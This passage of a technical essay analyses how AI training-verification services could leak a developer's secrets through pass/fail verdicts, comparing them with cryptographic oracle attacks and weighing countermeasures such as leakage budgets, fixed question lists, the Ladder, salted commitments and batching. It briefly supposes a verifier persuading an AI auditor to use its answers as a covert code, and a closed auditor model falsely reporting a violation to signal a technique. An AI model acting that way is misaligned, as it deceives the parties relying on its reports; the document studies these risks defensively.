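| Link between answer and secret | Almost none if the prover is honest | Direct | Direct, if the program creates one |
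| Cheap repetition | Thousands to millions of checks | Dozens of questions per session | Many runs once a program has approval |
| Short or divisible secret | Present, but the question does not test it | Settings, keys, single facts | Settings, keys, single facts |
| No detection | Deliberate faults leave a trace | Questions may look legitimate | The program may look legitimate |

Re-execution is a weak oracle. The verifier chooses which segment to check, but can only test whether the recorded inputs produce the recorded result. For an honest prover the answer is yes, whatever the weights and data are, so by the formula for H(p) the answer reveals almost nothing about them. The verifier can't multiply a weight by a chosen number and resubmit it, as Bleichenbacher did with a ciphertext, because the altered data would no longer match the hash.

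Honest runs sometimes fail, however. AI chips may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding and therefore the last digits of the result. Whether a check passes could then depend slightly on the data. Cankaya wants the prover to record the type of chip, the software versions, how the chips divided the work and how many inputs they processed together, so that the auditing environment can reproduce every digit. If one honest check in 1,000 still failed, each answer would reveal at most 0.011 of a bit, so a thousand checks would reveal at most 11 bits, and far less if the failures were random.

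The prover may reveal more voluntarily. Cankaya allows for a public version of the manifest, in which the prover labels one range of hashes as an answer to a user and another as a file download. These labels help the verifier choose what to challenge, but they also show how the prover uses its servers, even if the verifier never runs a check.

An oracle is much stronger if the verifier can write the questions. Bleichenbacher needed about a million queries because he could ask only whether a multiple of the message had the right format. A verifier who can put any true/false question to an AI auditor can ask directly whether the learning rate is above 0.0003. The verifier doesn't need malleability, and almost every answer can provide a full bit of information.

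Such questions are also hard to recognise as an attack. An auditor might reasonably ask whether the code contains a password by mistake, then where it is and what kind of characters it uses. In Rowstron's basic design, the prover sees the auditor's file requests during the session but reads the questions only in the log afterwards. He mentions that the prover could approve each question first. This would catch a crude request for the first bit of a key, but would be less effective against a series of questions that each have a plausible purpose.

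The danger grows if the verifier can also choose the model's inputs. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), auditors load test code and datasets into a trusted execution environment, where they run on a developer's confidential model, and the results go to a public registry. An auditor who could keep changing the dataset based on earlier scores would have the kind of access that hard-label extraction exploits. Each score would also reveal more than a label does. Hard-label extraction needed billions of queries even for tiny networks, which would be expensive here because running a benchmark in the prototype cost 2.2 times as much as on an ordinary CPU and 21.7 times as much as on a GPU.

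Running new programs on old evidence falls between these two kinds of check, but closer to the questions. Cankaya wants to keep the records so that the verifier can check them again later with better software. A cheating prover would have to guess which tricks future programs would still miss. But an honest prover can't predict those programs either, so it can't know in advance how much its stored records will reveal. It also can't change the secret after a leak, the way someone can change a stolen password, because the hashes fix the evidence permanently.

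Suppose a rule limits how much computer code a developer may use as training data. The verifier's first program flags the run if code makes up more than half of the data, and the run passes. A revised program lowers the threshold to a quarter, and the run fails. Each revision might have a respectable reason, such as a new study of the risks, but ten of them, each halving the remaining range as in the number game, would tell the verifier the share of code to within a tenth of a percentage point.

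Cankaya's computers could refuse any program that the prover has not signed. This protects the prover only if the prover understands what it signs. People can read a short program that compares a number with a threshold, but Cankaya also envisions using language models as inspectors. Nobody can read billions of weights and list everything that would make such a model raise an alarm.

### Which secrets are short enough

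The length of the secret matters more than the number of answers. A model with a trillion weights of 8 bits each contains 8 × 10^12 bits. The table compares this model with two short secrets at two rates. The first is a million verdicts a day, roughly the scale that Cankaya expects, and the second is one verdict every 88 seconds, the average time per question in Rowstron's 21 audits. The table assumes that every verdict carries a full bit.

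| Secret | Verdicts needed | At a million a day | At one every 88 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion 8-bit weights | 8 × 10^12 | 21,900 years | 22 million years |
| A 256-bit key | 256 | 22 seconds | 6 hours |
| A choice among 1,000 settings | 10 | 1 second | 15 minutes |

The weights are far too long to steal this way, but a short secret could be stolen unless the developer restricts the questions or the total number of answers. Slowing the service down would not help enough. At Rowstron's constant 20 minutes per answer, stealing a 256-bit key would still take less than four days.

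Real verdicts would each carry less than a full bit, but an attacker could still recover short secrets quickly. Bleichenbacher's attack used about a thousand times as many queries as the theoretical minimum. At a million verdicts a day, an equally inefficient attack would find a 256-bit key in about six hours (256,000 verdicts) and determine which of 1,000 settings was chosen in about 15 minutes (10,000 verdicts).

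A limit on questions per session would slow the attacker down more. With 40 true/false questions per session, learning the key would take seven sessions, or four if the attacker persuaded the AI auditor to use all four answers as a code. Learning the choice of settings would take only one session.

A key is at risk only if the auditing environment holds it or it appears in the evidence. Developers sometimes leave passwords and access keys in their code by accident, and Rowstron gives "contains no hardcoded secrets" as an example of something a verifier might want to establish. Training settings are harder to keep out of the environment because re-executing a training step requires the learning rate.

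### When the service's own encryption is the oracle

The original attacks could apply directly to some designs, because verification services encrypt evidence, logs and connections. A mistake in that encryption could disclose far more than the verdicts do.

*Auditor in a box* proposes a way for an AI company to monitor customers' conversations for misuse without being able to read them later. The company encrypts each conversation with the box's public key and stores only the ciphertext. To run an approved check, it sends the ciphertexts to the box, which decrypts them internally. The company can therefore send altered ciphertexts. If the box reacted differently to a badly formatted one, the company could recover conversations that the signed plan was supposed to protect, as in Bleichenbacher's or Vaudenay's attack. Limiting the approved output to one bit would not prevent this, because the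 leak would come from an error message or a delay before the check began.

In Rowstron's design, the verifier receives a ciphertext that only the prover can decrypt. It is an encrypted log, given to both sides at the end of a session, which the prover can use to show a court, for example, how the auditor reached its conclusions. The log contains the full transcript, including the contents of the files the auditor read. The 21 audits involved between 204 and 1,046 requests to list, search or read files, so a log could contain a large part of the code.

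The verifier can keep this log indefinitely. If the prover's private key ever leaks, the verifier can read the whole log, and the 80-bit limit will have protected nothing. The verifier could also read the log if one of the prover's servers used that key and revealed padding errors. If the key is lattice-based and the server does no re-encryption check, fewer than 2,000 of the server's answers could be enough to recover the key itself.

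Cankaya avoids this problem by never letting confidential data leave the prover's facility, even in encrypted form. The verifier receives only hashes, which no key can turn back into the data. This adds cost because every large data centre needs its own guarded auditing environment. A shared environment would be easier to guard, but the prover would have to send it encrypted evidence. Cankaya prefers separate environments for secrecy but leaves open what governments would accept.

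### The verdict is the product

Web servers leaked a one-bit answer to attackers by accident, so their designers could try to hide it, but the purpose of a verification service is to give that answer. If the service returned a random verdict whenever a check failed, it would protect the prover's secrets but verify nothing.

Designers of such a service can therefore only control what the verdict depends on. If a verifier thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the prover has broken an agreed rule, a truthful verdict carries 0.47 bits of information, and the verifier is entitled to all of it. The problem arises when the verdict also depends on something outside the rule, such as the setting number in the example of the 437th check. The prover can't tell from the verdict alone whether this has happened, so it has to examine the question, the program and the computers that produced the answer.

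It is unclear how much leakage beyond the agreed result a prover should tolerate. Cankaya writes that there is "practically no tolerance for leakage to the verifier", but also asks what leakage budget might be acceptable for technical failures and retries, without proposing a number.

A commenter on the proposal for an auditor in a box suggested replacing the open model with a closed one, which a prover could not practise deceiving beforehand. A closed model could leak the use of a particular training technique by reporting an unrelated violation whenever it detected that technique. The accusation would fail on appeal, but by then the verifier would know about the technique. The commenter thought this might be acceptable, since only a few bits would leak even in the worst case. A majority vote among five models from auditors in five countries would reduce the risk further, because three of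 them would have to collude.

The two views assume very different numbers of checks. *Auditor in a box* describes a recurring audit that releases perhaps one bit a week. Even if every bit went to an attacker, leaking a 256-bit key would take almost five years, and a developer could replace the key long before then. In Cankaya's system, one leaked bit per check could add up to a million bits a day. They also differ in how hostile the parties are, since the post includes audits of a friendly company, whereas Cankaya assumes hostile governments.

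But some secrets can leak even at a low rate. At one bit a week, identifying which of 1,000 settings was used would take only ten weeks. In the commenter's example, the verifier needs just one bit to learn whether a competitor uses a certain technique, which may be what it wanted to know.

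## Which countermeasures carry over

If one well-chosen verdict can reveal whether a developer uses a certain technique, no practical limit on the number of verdicts protects every secret. Cryptographers ended most one-bit oracle attacks by making the answers predictable. Authenticated encryption and the re-encryption check make every altered ciphertext fail, whatever the secret is. A verification service can only partly copy this. Re-execution checks on an honest prover predictably pass, but other questions are worth asking only because the verifier doesn't know the answer. For those, the service has to limit the number of answers, restrict the questions or merge the results, and each of these can make cheating harder to detect.

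### Limits on the number of verdicts

By the counting rule, k pass/fail verdicts reveal at most k bits whatever the verifier asks, so a prover can rely on this cap without understanding the questions. But the count must cover all sessions that involve the same secret. TLS ended the session after every error, and the attack on Outlook Express still worked because the next session carried the same password.

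The count also has to cover all verifiers together. Under Rowstron's cap of 80 bits per session, three governments that each ran four sessions a year on the same files and shared the answers could learn up to 960 bits a year.

If the limit counts only completed checks, and a check that ends in a technical error is run again, a verifier who can cause errors can also collect any number of extra answers before each completed check. Detailed error codes further increase the total information leaked. Cankaya distinguishes three ways in which a check can end early: the prover's data are missing or don't match the hash, re-execution gives a different result, or the computers disagree. With a pass and a rule violation, that makes five outcomes, which can carry up to 2.3 bits per check.

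Training a new model doesn't reset the count if the developer reuses the same settings or data. The safest rule is to keep one running total for all evidence that shares a secret, across all verifiers and sessions, including retries and errors. A daily limit by itself only delays the leak, because the prover must keep the evidence for as long as the verifier may challenge it.

Even a strict limit on the total number of verdicts protects long secrets much better than short ones. A million verdicts would reveal at most one eight-millionth of the information in a trillion 8-bit weights. The table shows what happens to shorter secrets if every verdict gives the attacker a full bit. The last column uses Cankaya's formula to show what an honest verifier could detect with the same number of verdicts. If a share p of the prover's computations break the rules, n random checks find at least one of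 them with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Verdicts allowed | One of 1,000 settings | 256-bit key | Chance of catching violations in 1% of computations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 31 candidates left | at least 251 bits unknown | 5% |
| 100 | found | at least 156 bits unknown | 63% |
| 300 | found | found | 95% |

A cap of 100 would keep the key safe, because nobody can guess 156 unknown bits. But a cap low enough to protect the setting would make the checks almost useless, at least if each verdict covers only one check.

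### Expensive checks as a limit

Re-execution and proofs also limit the number of answers, because they take so much computation. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose proving individual steps of a training run. They estimate that one step for a model with 405 billion parameters would involve about 26 trillion constraints, the elementary equations that a proof has to satisfy. They assume that a cluster of 1,024 graphics processors can handle a billion constraints a second, so each proof would take about seven hours and the cluster could produce about 1,200 proofs a year.

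This limit also restricts honest verification. A sample of 300 steps would occupy the cluster for about 90 days.

A prover also can't rely on verification continuing to require so much computation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues are looking for a mathematical shortcut that would reduce the main part of that work by a factor of 10 to 100, and similar improvements greatly reduced the work needed for Bleichenbacher's attack. Only repeating or proving a computation takes this much work. Comparing a learning rate with a threshold takes almost no time once the evidence is in the auditing environment, so the limit would barely slow a verifier interested in settings.

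### Questions fixed in advance

Fixing the questions in advance stops the verifier from using one answer to choose the next question. If a secret number has 2^20 possible values (about a million), twenty adaptive threshold questions identify it exactly, as in the number game.

If the verifier has to choose all 20 thresholds beforehand, the answers reveal far less. A number above one threshold is also above every lower one, so the answers, ordered from the lowest threshold to the highest, must be a run of "yes" followed by a run of "no". The run of "yes" can have any length from 0 to 20, which gives 21 possible patterns, or 4.4 bits. If the thresholds are evenly spaced, about 50,000 candidates remain.

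Partly fixed lists fall in between. If the verifier asks about q thresholds at a time and chooses the next group after seeing the answers, each group divides the remaining range into q + 1 parts.

| How the verifier asks 20 questions | Patterns | Maximum leak |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 at once | 21 | 4.4 bits |
| 2 rounds of 10 | 121 | 6.9 bits |
| 5 rounds of 4 | 3,125 | 11.6 bits |
| 10 rounds of 2 | 59,049 | 15.8 bits |
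| 20 rounds of 1 | 1,048,576 | 20 bits |

For example, a new list of four thresholds every year would leak up to 11.6 bits in five years if all the lists were for the same number.

These savings depend on using threshold questions, because twenty fixed questions about the number's binary digits still distinguish all 2^20 values. The attacks on RSA with fixed multipliers and on a dataset with random signs worked for a similar reason.

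No prover would knowingly approve a question about a binary digit, but a verifier could disguise one. Suppose the prover picked one of 1,000 known training configurations. The verifier numbers the configurations in binary and makes ten lists, one for each digit position, each containing the roughly 500 configurations with a 1 in that position. It describes each list as configurations with possible safety problems and asks whether the prover's choice is on it. Each list might look reasonable on its own, but the ten answers together identify the choice.

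Both sides therefore have to approve the content of the questions as well as their number. The prover can test a proposed list by working out the answers for every plausible value of the secret and counting the distinct patterns. Twenty thresholds give 21 patterns, while the ten disguised lists give 1,000. This test is easy for a short list of settings and a simple program, but impractical if a language model determines the answers.

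Statisticians also distinguish between fixed and adaptive questions, but mainly because an analyst who keeps choosing questions to suit one sample ends up finding patterns that exist only in that sample. In *Tight Bounds for Answering Adaptively Chosen Concentrated Queries*, Rapoport, Cohen and Stemmer (2025) study how many adaptive questions about averages a service can answer accurately. With n independent records, efficient methods can answer a number of questions that grows with n². If the records are correlated, methods that add random noise to each answer can handle only a number that grows with n, even when each question would be harmless if fixed in advance. In their proof, the attacker uses the noisy answers to recover the sample.

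A fixed list of questions solves the accuracy problem more easily than the secrecy problem. Rapoport and colleagues point out that a service can answer these harmless questions with the exact averages from its sample. But the simulation in *AuditLock* showed that enough exact averages can identify every hidden label.

### What a fixed list misses

A prover who knows the list of questions before training can stay just inside every threshold and break rules that the list doesn't cover. A permanently fixed list also rules out Cankaya's plan to screen old records with newer software.

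The protocol in *AuditLock* fixes the files to be tested, the analyses, the tolerance for each and the schedule before anyone opens the protected data. The custodian may also list M permitted changes of plan beforehand and choose one after seeing the data. The required sample size then grows logarithmically with M. With 35 checks and a 5 percent error rate, allowing 100 plans instead of one takes about 64 percent more records for the same precision. The larger sample keeps the conclusions statistically valid but doesn't limit what they reveal, so a prover would still have to count the patterns across all the plans.

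The protocol also requires a negative control, a test case that the audit must reject. Training verification could do the same by running the checking program on made-up records that contain a known violation. Both sides already know the correct answer, so the test reveals nothing about the prover's secrets, and a correct result gives the verifier some assurance that the program can detect this kind of violation.

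### The Ladder

In a machine learning competition, the organiser keeps the correct labels for a set of test data secret but has to answer many queries about them. Contestants submit predictions, and a public leaderboard shows their scores. Contestants can use these scores to fit the hidden labels without building a better model. Kaggle, which hosts such competitions, limited how often contestants could submit and, to some extent, how many digits of each score they saw.

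In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) call such limits "poorly understood heuristics". They tested Kaggle's scoring with an attack that submits random labels, keeps the submissions that score better than chance and combines them by majority vote on each label. With 4,000 hidden labels, the combined submission scored much better than chance, even though it was no better than guessing on new data. In a similar test with 1,000 labels, described in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, Zheng (2015) raised the score from 50 to 80 percent within 1,000 submissions.

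Blum and Hardt's alternative, the Ladder, shows a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set step, and rounds it to a multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the contestant can't tell a slight improvement from a failure. The following example uses a step of 10 percentage points.

| Submission | Actual accuracy | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 50% |
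| 2 | 57% | 50% |
| 3 | 64% | 60% |
| 4 | 61% | 60% |
| 5 | 73% | 70% |
| 6 | 69% | 70% |

The score can rise only about ten times, however many submissions the contestant makes. The whole series of answers is therefore easy to summarise by recording when each rise came and what the new score was. For a step of η and t submissions, Blum and Hardt prove that the answers fit into

(1/η + 2) × log2(4t/η)

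bits. The next table compares this bound with a leaderboard that rounds to the same 10-point steps but shows every score.

| Submissions | Every score shown | Ladder |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 346 bits | 144 bits |
| 1,000 | 3,459 bits | 183 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 million bits | 303 bits |

The Ladder cost honest contestants little. When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition, the rankings hardly changed.

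A verification service could report the worst violation found so far and update the report only after finding one that is worse by a set step. If the only step is from "no violation" to "violation", this is the same as stopping at the first failure, which leaks at most log2(r + 1) bits in r checks. However, the verifier wouldn't learn of violations smaller than the step, or of later ones no worse than the first. The Ladder also gives short secrets little protection, since even 144 bits is far more than the ten needed to identify one of 1,000 settings.

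Zheng found two ways around the Ladder. One exploits the version that Blum and Hardt used in both of their experiments, which sets its own step. This version requires a smaller improvement when a submission's results differ little from the previous ones, so an attacker who changes only two labels at a time can raise the score by getting both right.

The other way is to open more accounts. Zheng's bound on the leaderboard's error grows with the cube root of the number of accounts, so eight accounts double it. A contestant who opens a new account for every submission sees every score, and the Ladder then works no better than an ordinary leaderboard.

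Exact rankings are risky even without scores. In another of Zheng's attacks, the attacker alternates between two accounts, changing one label each time and checking which account ranks higher. This recovers every label with about one submission per label, close to the theoretical minimum for yes/no answers.

Blum and Hardt had already suggested running one Ladder for each rank on the board instead of one for each team, an approach that doesn't require each contestant to have only one account. In training verification, the equivalent would be a single report shared by all verifiers. If each verifier received a separate report, several of them could pool their results, like a contestant with several accounts.

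### One list on many checkpoints

During training, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the model and its training state. A verifier might want to ask the same questions about each checkpoint. Even if the questions stay the same, the answers can reveal more each time because the quantity they depend on changes.

Suppose the developer starts with a secret learning rate of 0.0003 and lowers it by 1 percent between checkpoints, a schedule the verifier knows. The list contains only one question, whether the current rate is above 0.0001. The answer is "yes" until the rate has fallen 110 times, then "no". The verifier can calculate from the time of the change that the starting rate was between 0.000299 and 0.000302. A single fixed question on 200 checkpoints can produce 201 patterns of answers, or 7.7 bits, because lowering the rate has the same effect as raising the threshold.

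If the verifier can also choose which checkpoint to test next, the testing becomes adaptive again, and halving can find the change among 200 checkpoints in only eight verdicts.

The leakage budget therefore has to treat each use of the list as a new set of questions, and the two sides also have to fix the checkpoints or choose them at random. Alternatively, the service could test every checkpoint and report only whether all of them complied. That would reduce the leak to one bit, but the verifier wouldn't know when a violation began or how long it lasted.

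### Three uses of commitments

Verification designs use commitments for three purposes, and only two of them help to protect the prover's secrets.

Having the prover commit to the evidence protects only the verifier, because it stops the prover from changing the evidence after learning what will be checked. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the developer publishes hashes of the training specification, the starting weights and the data before training. During training, it adds hashes of intermediate results to a chain. The auditor signs the end of a finished section of the chain, which freezes that section, and only then reveals the random seed that selects the samples. The team estimates that this hashing would add 0.5 to 1.5 percent to the cost of training.

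The verifier commits to its questions so that it can't change them after seeing an answer. It hashes the list together with some random bits, hands over the hash, and reveals the list later. This has a further advantage over publishing the list, because a dishonest prover can't prepare for questions it hasn't seen. But the prover also has to approve the questions. The following order allows both:

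1. Before training, the two sides agree on the kinds of question allowed and on the maximum number of answer patterns.
2. The verifier commits to its list.
3. The prover trains the model and commits to the evidence.
4. The verifier reveals the list, and the prover checks that it keeps to the agreement.
5. Both sides contribute random numbers that together select the sample, and the auditing environment runs the checks.

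At step 4, the prover may reject a question only for breaking the agreement, because a general veto would let it refuse any question it expected to fail. Selecting the sample jointly, as TRIS did by combining a seed from each side, also stops the verifier from aiming checks at a part of the run that interests it for other reasons, but the verifier then cannot follow up a suspicion immediately.

The other party needs to receive the commitment before the check begins. *AuditLock* recorded hashes of the plans for its two main rounds of tests locally, but obtained public timestamps only after the tests. The timestamps therefore can't prove to an outsider that the plans came first.

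Finally, both sides sign the checking program, so that neither can replace it. Cankaya points out that checking a signature is simple enough for a small, specialised chip, even if the program is complex. The signature also has to cover the thresholds, the choice of inputs, the output format and the number of runs. Otherwise the verifier could run an approved program repeatedly with different thresholds. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose one public program for all models, with the differences between models in a private specification, so the two sides would need to review the program only once. But if every new program needs the prover's signature, the verifier can't respond quickly to a new way of cheating.

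None of these commitments reduces what a verdict reveals. If a signed program compares committed data with a threshold, a "yes" reveals as much as it would without the signature or the commitment. The second and third uses help the prover only by restricting which questions the verifier can ask.

### Guessing what is behind a hash

If a commitment is just a hash of a secret, with no randomness added, it can leak the secret without any verdict, because the verifier can hash guesses and compare the results. At a billion hashes a second, trying 1,000 settings takes a millionth of a second. The verifier does this on its own computers, so the prover can't detect it and a limit on questions doesn't prevent it.

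The prover can prevent this by adding secret random bits, called a salt, before hashing. With a 128-bit salt, the verifier would have to try 2^128 values for each setting. The prover discloses the salt only inside the auditing environment, which can then check the hash.

The seed for the random numbers used in training can serve the same purpose. It is part of the specification that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want developers to hash, so a long, random seed would make the whole specification impossible to guess. If a developer used 42 as the seed, only the model's design and settings would protect it from being guessed.

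A Merkle tree's root is harder to test guesses against because it depends on every entry. But if the prover reveals one entry to show that it belongs to the tree, it also has to reveal the hash of the neighbouring entry. If that hash is unsalted, the verifier can test guesses about the neighbour.

The same problem could affect Cankaya's network taps, which send the verifier hashes of all traffic in and out of a group of servers. If the taps hashed unencrypted traffic without a salt, a verifier who suspected that the developer was loading a particular public dataset could split its own copy into packets in the same way and look for matching hashes. Cankaya wants network traffic to be exactly reproducible so that the prover can explain every byte of it, and that reproducibility would make the comparison easier.

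Properly salting a commitment does not reduce detection power, because the prover still can't change the data and the auditing environment can still check them.

### Proofs hide the evidence but not the answer

With zero-knowledge proofs, the evidence never reaches a computer the verifier controls, which rules out deliberate faults that depend on a secret. But the choice of which statements to prove matters as much as before.

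Suppose a verifier knows that a training run used between 10^24 and 10^26 calculations, and can demand proof that the total is below any limit it chooses. If the developer can prove this, the verifier tries a lower limit; otherwise it tries a higher one. Nine such demands reveal the total to within 1 percent, even though every proof is perfectly zero-knowledge.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues avoid this by having the developer publish its limits before training. Each later proof adds the calculations from one training step to a running total and shows that the total is still below the published limit. An honest developer passes every time, so the verifier can predict the answers and learns almost nothing from them. They accept that other public information would reveal the number of layers and the approximate size of the model.

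As with re-execution, the proofs would cover only a sample. The checker would recalculate 4,605 randomly chosen numbers in each result it tests. If at least 1 percent of the numbers in a result were wrong, it would almost certainly detect an error. If only one in 10,000 were wrong, the chance of detecting an error would fall to 37 percent.

All this is still a design. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation (the calculation that determines how training should change the weights) for a full language model in the arithmetic that graphics processors use. They call producing one the riskiest part of their plan and estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about three years.

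### Making failures look alike

A verification service can't copy the implicit rejection used in TLS. If a failed check produced a random verdict, half of all cheats would pass, and honest provers would come under suspicion whenever the environment had a technical fault.

The service can still hide the reason for a failure. It could replace Cankaya's five outcomes with two, "passed" and "not passed", which limits each check to one bit. The prover's equipment would have to send "not passed" if the computers hadn't agreed by a deadline, because silence would otherwise be a third outcome.

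A single failure code makes it harder to tell who is at fault. Missing data suggests the prover is responsible, while a disagreement between the computers may be the fault of either side or neither. The environment could show the detailed reason to the prover, which already knows the evidence, and disclose it to the verifier only in a formal investigation with its own leakage budget. The verifier would then need that investigation to tell a broken cable from a violation.

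The single code also doesn't stop the verifier's computer from forcing a failure when a secret has a certain value. A majority vote among the three computers would protect the prover from this, because one wrong answer couldn't change the result. But it would protect the verifier less than requiring all three to agree, because the verifier would have to accept a pass that its own computer had rejected if the prover's and the third party's computers both reported a pass.

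Response times also need to be constant. Rowstron suggests 20 minutes per answer, though he did not build this into his system. At that rate, his longest audit of someone else's code would take 18 hours. The fixed time has to be long enough for every permitted check. If a check could run over the limit for some values of a secret, the verifier could learn the value from the timeout. The agreed program therefore needs a firm limit on its work, such as Rowstron's maximum of 50 file requests per question. The program might miss some violations because it would have to stop before finding them.

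### Batched verdicts

A batched verdict reveals only whether all the checks in a batch passed. Cankaya proposes releasing verdicts in batches to hide their timing, but merging the results into one verdict would reduce the leak more.

If the environment runs 3,000 re-execution checks and reports each result separately, a single deliberate fault can reveal up to 11.6 bits. If it merges the results into five verdicts of 600 checks each, the verifier can learn at most five bits from all of them, so batching can protect even fairly short secrets. The environment still performs all 3,000 checks, which gives it a 95 percent chance of catching at least one violation if 0.1 percent of the prover's computations break the rules. With only five checks, the chance would be 0.5 percent.

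When a batch fails, the verifier doesn't learn which check failed. It could find one bad check among 600 with at most ten more verdicts by repeatedly halving the failed batch. But each verdict would count towards the leakage budget, and a verifier who could freely choose what went into each batch would have an adaptive oracle again. It may be better to let the prover find and explain the failed check, and have the auditing environment confirm the explanation.

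Honest failures, where a check fails although the prover did nothing wrong, are a more serious problem. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect hardware faults to silently corrupt roughly 100 to 1,000 results in a large training run. If one check in 1,000 fails this way, a batch of 300 checks fails 26 percent of the time and a batch of 3,000 fails 95 percent of the time.

The environment could allow each batch a few failures. In a batch of 3,000 checks, an honest prover would have three failures on average and would exceed a limit of six about 3 percent of the time. A prover that also breaks the rules in 0.1 percent of its computations would have six failures on average and exceed that limit 39 percent of the time. If honest checks never failed, the limit could be zero, and the same prover would exceed it 95 percent of the time. Making re-execution reproduce every digit, and repeating a failed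 check inside the environment before counting it, would recover much of the lost detection power without releasing another verdict.

Batching suits checks that an honest prover should always pass. It is less useful when the verifier needs the individual answers, such as which of several permitted training methods a developer used.
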